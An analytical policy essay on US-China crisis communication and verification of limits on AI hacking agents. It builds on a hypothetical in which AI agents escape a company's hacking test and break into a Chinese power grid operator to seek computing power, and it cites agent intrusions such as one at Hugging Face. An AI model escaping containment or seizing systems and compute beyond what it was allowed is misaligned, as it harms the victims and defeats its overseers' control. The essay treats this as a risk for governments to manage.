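Suppose that during a month of tension over Taiwan, AI agents escape from a hacking test at an American AI company. Looking for more computing power, they break into the network of a power company in southern China.

At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the power company's security staff see an intruder using a stolen password on a server that holds maintenance plans. It is working through rented machines in Singapore with free hacking tools, and it takes 300 actions an hour, the same pace as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. By 6 a.m. it has taken 1,200 actions, and officials in Beijing have heard about the intrusion. The defenders could watch quietly to learn more or cut the intruder off at once, but it is now one step away from the computers that control the grid.

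They cut that connection and send Washington a message at 8 a.m., which is 7 p.m. on Monday in Washington. They give the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses, ask whether the intruder is American, and ask Washington to stop the intrusion if so. They don't explain how they detected it.

The American duty officer confirms within minutes that the message has arrived, and writes that she is checking and will reply by a set time. She doesn't deny American involvement because she may not know about secret operations. A denial could be wrong, and then nobody would believe the next message. She then asks the intelligence agencies and the main AI companies to compare the addresses with their own records.

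On Wednesday one company finds a match, faster than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, because it has a list of addresses to search for. In its reply, Washington names the company, describes the test and says that the agents will stop at noon Beijing time on Thursday. Stopping them at once would be better, but an announced time lets Chinese technicians see that the sender controls the agents. As a compromise, Washington could have most of them stopped immediately and one left running until noon, cut off from anything important. The reply also lists every password the agents stole and every way back in that they left, so that the Chinese can check the list against what they find.

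None of this proves that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could send the same reply. But some evidence is harder to fake. If the agents also broke into a Brazilian university and a Canadian shop that week, they were more plausibly looking for computing power than attacking China. The company could also have sent a digital fingerprint of its test records to a neutral body every hour. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal the records' contents, but they would let the body check later that nobody had rewritten the records after the Chinese complaint.

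Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking that an attack is nine times as likely as an accident. Each piece of evidence changes the odds according to

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it was an attack ÷ chance if it was an accident).

If an American reply of this kind is twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, the officials' odds that it was an attack fall from 9 to 4.5, which is still an 82 percent chance. If Washington had reported the intrusion before the officials noticed it, they might consider such a report 20 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, and the odds would fall to 0.45, or a 31 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but a state that wants to be believed has a strong reason to call first. It can only do so if its own companies tell it about accidents quickly, and OpenAI told Australia about its Australian breach 29 days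 after recording it.

The case is much more awkward if Cyber Command did order the intrusion. Washington would then probably refuse to comment. But if it always admitted accidents, China could infer from a refusal that the intrusion was deliberate. To protect its secret operations, Washington would have to either stay silent about some accidents too, which would weaken the channel, or lie, which would ruin the channel once China found out. Both governments could avoid this problem only in places where neither ran secret operations, which is another argument for staying out of each other's power grids.

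### What one side could check

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could verify the cap because a missile is large, takes a long time to build and can't be in two places at once. They could also count the missiles at a base without learning how to stop one.

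A limit on the number of hacking agents would mean nothing, because an agent is a file and its owner can run a thousand copies today and none tomorrow. Inspectors would have to examine an agent to learn what it can do, and by then they would know how to defend against it. They also could not easily distinguish an agent built for attack from one built to test a country's own networks, because the difference may be a line of instructions. The human involvement that Bessent described would be no easier to check, since a government could produce logs afterwards that show an officer's approval.

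Limits on the effects of attacks are easier to check. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers or blacks out a city, the damage will be obvious. The victim still has to find out who did it, which free tools such as ARTEX make harder. But investigators would put far more effort into a blackout than into a theft, and several countries could compare evidence. An attacker who fears starting a war by accident also has some reason to comply with the limits.

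A ban on hidden access would be more valuable, because it would cover pre-positioning, and harder to check. Suppose a careful search of one power company has a probability p of finding an intruder who is there. If the rival has broken into n companies, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each search has only a 10 percent chance of finding an intruder, the chance that at least one search succeeds is 10 percent for one company, 65 percent for ten and 88 percent for 20. Searches could therefore expose a broad campaign like Volt Typhoon even if each one usually failed, while a rival that kept access to a single important target would probably go undetected. These figures are too high if the intruders use one method that every search misses. Whoever finds an intruder must also still show which country was responsible.

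States can also check some limits on an agent's design, but only after somebody captures a copy. Researchers who took apart Stuxnet found that it would stop spreading after 24 June 2012. States could agree that any self-copying agent must carry an expiry date and a limit on where it spreads, and a victim could read both from the code. But the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to erase themselves, which would destroy the best evidence that it had built them with these limits.

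A realistic agreement would therefore begin with a ban on disrupting hospitals, power and water in peacetime. Banning access to those systems as well would go beyond the UN norm, but China seems unlikely to accept that, because its hackers appear to want the access for a war over Taiwan. Beijing would be giving up something it considers useful in exchange for an American promise, and neither government could fully check whether the other was complying.

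### Whether the talks are worth having

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should get used to talking before the first emergency. In the hypothetical case, the duty officer's cautious answer is useful only if her Chinese counterpart understands that it isn't an evasion, and people learn that from routine messages and exercises. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called on 5 December for a hotline between Western countries and China, because officials could mistake a technical fault that disrupts services in several countries for an attack. She also wants shared incident reporting and coordinated safety assessments. Her support carries some weight because she knows well why such governments distrust each other.

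Chinese scholars at Fudan University (2026) were hopeful after the May summit, which they said had brought AI into a more practical strategic dialogue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found the competition unchanged and predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and test commitments. These views are compatible, since rivals most need a way to manage tensions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

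Each side mainly suspects that the other wants something else from the talks. The American side worries that Chinese officials will use them to learn about American models and to lobby against chip controls, as they did in Geneva. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that American calls for a slowdown looked in China like an attempt to protect a lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that questions about how Chinese laboratories test their models are really meant to find out how good the models are.

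The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wanted carries the greatest risk of probing. A good hacking test is also good training material, and Z.ai has shown how quickly a model improves when it practises on hacking tasks. The two sides could reduce the risk by sharing how they contain agents during a test while keeping the tasks secret. Each would benefit if the other's agents stayed off the internet, and the containment methods would not show either side how to build better agents.

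The incident channel reveals less information. A victim that reports an intrusion shows that it noticed, so a rival could send an agent into ten networks and use the complaints to work out which intrusions had gone unnoticed. But the victim can choose what to report, and it would have little to gain from silence in an emergency at a power station. The talks seem worth the risk for this narrow purpose, even for an official who believes the worst about the other side.

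Much of this still depends on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The 2015 promise had a published text and regular ministerial meetings, yet American officials were accusing China of breaking it within two years of Obama's departure. The agreement on human involvement in military action has no text, so the next president may have to rely on Bessent's account of it.
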